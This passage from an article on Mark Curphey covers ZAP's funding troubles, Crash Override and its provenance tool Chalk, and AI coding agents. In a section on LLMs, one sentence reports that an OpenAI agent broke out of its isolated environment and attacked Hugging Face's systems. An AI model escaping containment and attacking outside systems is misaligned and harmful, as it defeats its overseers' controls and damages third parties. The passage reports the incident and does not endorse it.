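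The arrangement soon collapsed. In a later post, the ZAP team reported that the funding expected through the Linux Foundation "has been withdrawn", without explaining who had withdrawn it or why. The team said that ZAP would not join the foundation and that the Software Security Project would go ahead outside it. There is no known later record of the Software Security Project, and ZAP no longer belongs to any foundation.

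Crash Override, which Curphey had co-founded, committed to pay Bennetts and Pereira for two years through its Open Source Fellowship. They would spend 80% of their time on ZAP and the rest on other open source work. The ZAP team kept control of its plans and intellectual property. On The Application Security Podcast episode *Riding the Coat Tails of ZAP, without Open Source Funding*, Curphey and Bennetts urged companies that made money from ZAP to help pay for it. The show's notes describe Crash Override's support as "responsible marketing", meaning that the company hoped to improve its reputation and encourage others to follow.

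Bennetts did not expect the fellowship to solve the problem permanently. Donations had never come close to covering the work, and he ruled out grants, Springett's preferred remedy, as slow, uncertain and unfamiliar to his team. His first plan was to sell support, consultancy and the development of particular features. If that failed, he would consider changing the licence, which let companies build paid services on ZAP without giving anything back. He had in mind the stricter GNU AGPL, which requires a company that offers a modified version as an online service to share its changes. He expected large firms to pay for a commercial licence instead.

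He did not have to take that step. On 24 September 2024, before the two-year fellowship ended, the security company Checkmarx (2024) announced that it was hiring Bennetts, Pereira and a third project leader, Rick Mitchell, to work on both ZAP and the commercial scanner it had built on ZAP. ZAP (2024) called this by far the largest investment any one company had made in the project, and wrote that the project "may not have survived" without Crash Override.

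ZAP's experience supports Curphey's claim that a large security tool needs paid staff and that OWASP's donations could not provide them. The evidence for his remedy is weaker. ZAP's funding fell through at the Linux Foundation, his model for raising money, and companies then rescued the project one at a time, starting with his own. The shared fund he had proposed inside OWASP was never tried. The scanner is now called "ZAP by Checkmarx", and the team acknowledges that Checkmarx directly influences its plans. But the team still controls the project, and the code remains under its original open licence, so others could continue it if Checkmarx lost interest.

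## Crash Override and the turn to AI, 2022 to 2026

Curphey and John Viega started Crash Override in 2022, the year Curphey stood for OWASP's board. Viega, a member of OWASP's first technical committee, had co-written an early book on security for developers and helped design a widely used encryption method. He became chief executive. Curphey became chief marketing officer, so promoting the product is part of his job. According to *RSAC 2026 Innovation Sandbox*, a profile by another security vendor, NSFOCUS, the company is named after the hero's alias in the 1995 film *Hackers*. The company has no connection with the malware of the same name that attackers used against Ukraine's power grid in 2016.

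NSFOCUS reports that the founders interviewed hundreds of heads of security and engineering and concluded that the industry did not need another scanner. They decided to work on a more basic problem, which is that large companies often don't know what software they are running, who is responsible for it or what changed last. Open Raven had looked for data that companies had lost track of, and Crash Override would do something similar for software.

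### How Chalk works

A build is the automated step that turns source code into the software a company ships. Provenance is a record of the source code, authors and build that the software came from. Slides from a 2024 talk on Chalk at FOSDEM, an open source conference, reduce provenance to a few questions, such as who created the software and who packaged it. Companies usually have the answers, but they are spread across several systems that don't share information.

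Chalk, Crash Override's free open source tool, attaches the answers to the software. Help Net Security's *Chalk* (2023) introduced it to readers that October. For example, an online shop's payment service might start rejecting cards at two in the morning, when the engineer on call has never seen the service's code.

Weeks earlier, the shop changed its build server so that the Docker command starts Chalk instead. Docker builds containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Chalk then runs Docker, so every container passes through Chalk and programmers work as before.

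During the build, Chalk records the code's commit and branch, the people who made the changes, and details of the build machine. It also reads the file where a team lists the owners of its code. It creates a list of components, known as a software bill of materials or SBOM, using Docker's tool or a free one called Syft.

Chalk then writes a "chalk mark" into the finished container. The mark is a short piece of structured text that doesn't affect how the program runs. It begins with a fixed string, so Chalk can find it later, and includes an identifier that links the container to the fuller record. The shop chooses where to send that record, for example to a file or a storage service.

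The engineer runs Chalk's extract command on the failing container in production. The mark identifies a commit from the previous afternoon and the payments team. The engineer can then compare that commit with the last version that worked. Chalk can also change the container's start-up command so that a background process sends reports from production at regular intervals. With those reports, the engineer could look up the commit and the team without touching the container.

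The engineer now knows from Chalk which code is running, but not why it fails. The cause could be the new commit, an expired certificate or a fault at the bank. NSFOCUS writes that Crash Override's platform pinpoints the commit that caused a failure, but a record of the code's origin can't establish that.

### What the mark can prove

In *Chalk*, its introduction to the project, Crash Override calls the mark that Chalk adds to a file "tamperproof". Anyone who can change the file can also delete or rewrite the mark, so "tamper-evident" would be more accurate, and only if the customer has turned on signing. With signing on, Chalk uses a secret key to compute a signature, and a later check will fail if somebody has altered the mark.

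The company also promises that Chalk will never break a build. If a build fails with Chalk in place, Chalk reruns the original build without itself. That is a sensible design, but it means some software can ship without a mark, so a missing mark doesn't prove that a container came from somewhere suspicious.

Crash Override at first advertised level 2 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a scale for how far a customer can trust a record of provenance. By July 2026, Cankurt's independent product review, *Crash Override*, listed level 3. The FOSDEM slides describe level 1 as documentation of how the software was built, level 2 as a signed record from a hosted build service, and level 3 as requiring a hardened build service. Since level 3 concerns the build service itself, reaching it presumably depends on the customer's systems as well as on Chalk.

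Curphey's favourite use for Chalk was finding out which code is in production, which he called "Prod or not". He told Help Net Security that most users could then stop scanning most of their code, which would save them money and pointless work. This builds on the reasoning behind SourceClear, which checked whether a program could reach a vulnerable function. Chalk's records help show, before that check, whether anybody is running the program at all. But code outside production can still be harmful, because a team may deploy it later, and attackers can also target the tools that build software.

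He added that "nothing else solves those today", though he was a marketing chief describing his own product. Chalk relies on existing tools for much of the work, including Syft for listing components and Sigstore for signing. Its main contribution is to combine these tools and put the result inside the software.

Evidence of how well Chalk works comes mostly from the company and its associates. In a 2026 press release, *Chalk, the Open-Source Software Provenance Engine, Reaches General Availability*, Crash Override reports use at Fortune 50 scale and says Chalk cuts a 40-minute diagnosis to seconds, but gives no measurements. Gabriel Lawrence, a security executive at Toyota's North American business, praised the product in an earlier release and said he had worked with the team for years. Cankurt found Blackstone's logo among the customers, but Blackstone is also an investor. Chalk and a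 companion tool had about 474 stars, or bookmarks, between them on the code-hosting site GitHub in July 2026. That suggests limited interest among open source developers but reveals little about use inside large companies.

### From "engineering relationships" to AI-written code

In July 2025 Crash Override announced a $28 million seed round led by GV, Google's venture arm, and SYN Ventures. NSFOCUS puts Crash Override's earlier seed funding at $5.8 million. The company called its commercial product the first "engineering relationship management" platform, by analogy with the software that gives a sales department a single record of each customer. Curphey had used a similar analogy at Microsoft, where he wanted to build "ERP for Information Security".

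AI was already part of the pitch, mainly in the investors' remarks. Viega talked about teams that spend half a day working out what has broken and who owns it, while Erik Nordlander of GV warned that an "explosion of LLM-derived code" could bring new vulnerabilities.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text and code that can write both. A coding agent is an LLM set up to plan, write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, describes the agent as a harness, software around the model that gives it hidden instructions and tools. If a programmer asks the agent to add discount codes to an online shop, the model requests the relevant files and drafts a change. The harness runs the tests and returns any errors, and the model tries again.

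Blackstone contributed the code for a second tool, Ocular, as part of the funding deal. Ocular finds a company's code and containers, copies them to a separate system so that scans don't hold up the build, runs the company's chosen scanners and forwards the results. Crash Override said Ocular would improve its ability to analyse AI-generated code.

By early 2026 the company was emphasizing AI much more. *Crash Override* (2026), a profile that an AI system compiled for Lenny Zeltser's website without human checking, describes a pivot to discovering AI-generated code. According to NSFOCUS, which still uses the older label, the new functions list the AI tools that developers use, trace where the resulting code ends up, and compare how productive teams are with different tools.

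NSFOCUS says the platform detects AI assistants from patterns in the code and from network traffic to AI companies. This evidence is indirect, because people can write code that looks like a model's, and traffic to an AI service doesn't show which lines, if any, came from it. By July 2026 Crash Override had a more direct method. Cankurt describes a program on the developer's computer that records a coding agent's prompts, edits and commits and signs each one. Together with Chalk's mark, this can link a container in production to the prompt behind it. The record identifies who or what wrote the code but doesn't show whether the code is safe, and Cankurt advises customers to use a vulnerability scanner as well.

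The company had good commercial reasons to emphasise AI. In 2026 it was one of ten finalists in the Innovation Sandbox, a contest for security startups at the RSAC conference in San Francisco. VentureBeat reported, in an article sponsored by the organiser, that each finalist received a $5 million investment. An analyst at S&P Global described the contest's focus on AI agents as "nearly wholesale". Geordie AI, which tracks the AI agents running inside a company, won on 23 March. Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* compared Crash Override's product to an AirTag for software and predicted that larger firms would buy or absorb most of the finalists.

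Crash Override changed its pitch more than the underlying tool. When it declared Chalk ready for general use two days after the final, the company still presented the tool mainly as a way to find out what was running when an alarm went off. In the release, it mentioned AI mostly as a convenient way to query the records in ordinary language.

### The interview of March 2026

Six days before the contest final, Curphey appeared on the podcast Application Security Weekly. According to the hosts' episode notes, *Creating Better Security Guidance and Code with LLMs* (Security Weekly, 2026), he described updating documentation on writing secure code in the Go programming language. He also talked about recreating one of his own startups and prompted his agents to run a live demonstration.

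The notes don't identify the startup or the tools, or record what worked and what failed. They are the hosts' summary and don't quote Curphey. This interview is the main source for his views on AI, so they are known only in outline, and it is unclear whether they had changed by late 2026. The biography Security Weekly published with the episode was out of date, describing him as advising the Software Security Project, which "will be launched later in 2024".

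Guidance on secure code goes stale because programming languages change. The following example may not be Curphey's. Suppose the shop lets customers download invoices by file name. An attacker tries to reach files outside the invoice folder by asking for a name containing "../", which means "go up one folder". Older Go guides recommended tidying the path and checking that it still pointed inside the folder, which is easy to get wrong. In February 2025, Go 1.24 added a way to open a folder so that the program can't reach files outside it. A guide from 2020 predates this, and an LLM trained mostly on older Go code may well repeat the older method.

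Programmers can now give such a guide to a coding agent. SANS teaches this as the first level of control over AI coding tools, in which a project includes rules files that the agent receives with each task. At the second level, a separate agent supplies the relevant requirements when they are needed. In 2022, Curphey asked OWASP for precise instructions that developers could build into their automated steps, and a rules file for a coding agent closely fits that description.

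### Does an LLM need a good guide?

Drawing on the interview, the hosts wrote that LLMs "don't innovate on their own" and rely on their training data, so there should be authoritative sources on what secure code looks like. It is unknown whether Curphey put it that way.

The first half of that claim is wrong as a general statement. Later in 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so their results cannot have been in the training data. In a security example from July, an OpenAI agent broke out of its isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Willison reports that along the way it found a previously unknown vulnerability in JFrog's software for distributing packages.

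Good guidance is still useful, but for a different reason. In mathematics, a program can check every step of a formal proof, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas and keep one that passes. No comparable check covers everything that matters about a shop's security. A programmer will usually test that customers can see their own orders, but may never test that they can't see anyone else's. The shop also has to decide whether support staff should be able to see full card numbers, and even a very capable model can't work that out from the code alone.

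By this argument, a capable model probably gains little from another explanation of cross-site scripting, because it has already read many. It gains more from rules specific to the company, and from guidance on language changes that came after its training or that are outnumbered by older examples in its training data. Curphey's project of updating advice on Go was a good choice by that standard. But a better guide doesn't guarantee secure code, as OWASP warned human readers of its first guide in 2002.

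### Recreating a startup

Other developers have shown how quickly an agent can copy a product. In *Attack of the clones*, Alderson reports using an agent to reproduce most of the core functions of Linear, a commercial project-tracking service, with 20 prompts over a couple of evenings.

If Curphey chose SourceClear, the parts that read a program's dependencies and look them up in a database would probably have been easy. The database would have been harder, because SourceClear had relied on its researchers to check it. An LLM could now do much of that work, but someone would still have to check the results. Open Raven would have posed a different problem, since its product had to work with the many places where large companies keep data.

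A copy can also lack fixes made to the original. Ayende's *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects* discusses vinext, an AI-built version of the web framework Next.js made for the internet company Cloudflare. It reproduced some vulnerabilities that Next.js had already fixed, and Cloudflare had to pay people who reported flaws. In November 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer program curl, made a related complaint about rewrites of curl in another language. Willison quotes him as saying that they lacked about 200 recent bug fixes and that his team would make another 200 within a month.

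These cases suggest that an agent copying existing software would probably benefit more from a list of that software's past vulnerabilities, with a test for each, than from general advice on secure code. The flaws in vinext that Next.js had already fixed were avoidable in principle. The cases don't show how often AI-written code is insecure, and human programmers repeat old mistakes too.

Agents can also look for the flaws themselves. On 20 February 2026, less than a month before the interview, the AI company Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code Security, which searches code for vulnerabilities and proposes repairs for a person to approve. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that developers using it had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open source software that experts had missed, in some cases for decades. JFrog's shares fell by nearly 25%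 on the day of the release. CSIS thought investors had overreacted, but it listed Veracode (SourceClear's later home) and Checkmarx (ZAP's sponsor) among the companies whose core business was at risk. It also noted that a tool that reads source code can't easily determine whether attackers could exploit a flaw in a live system. Chalk's records could help by showing whether the flawed version is running and where.
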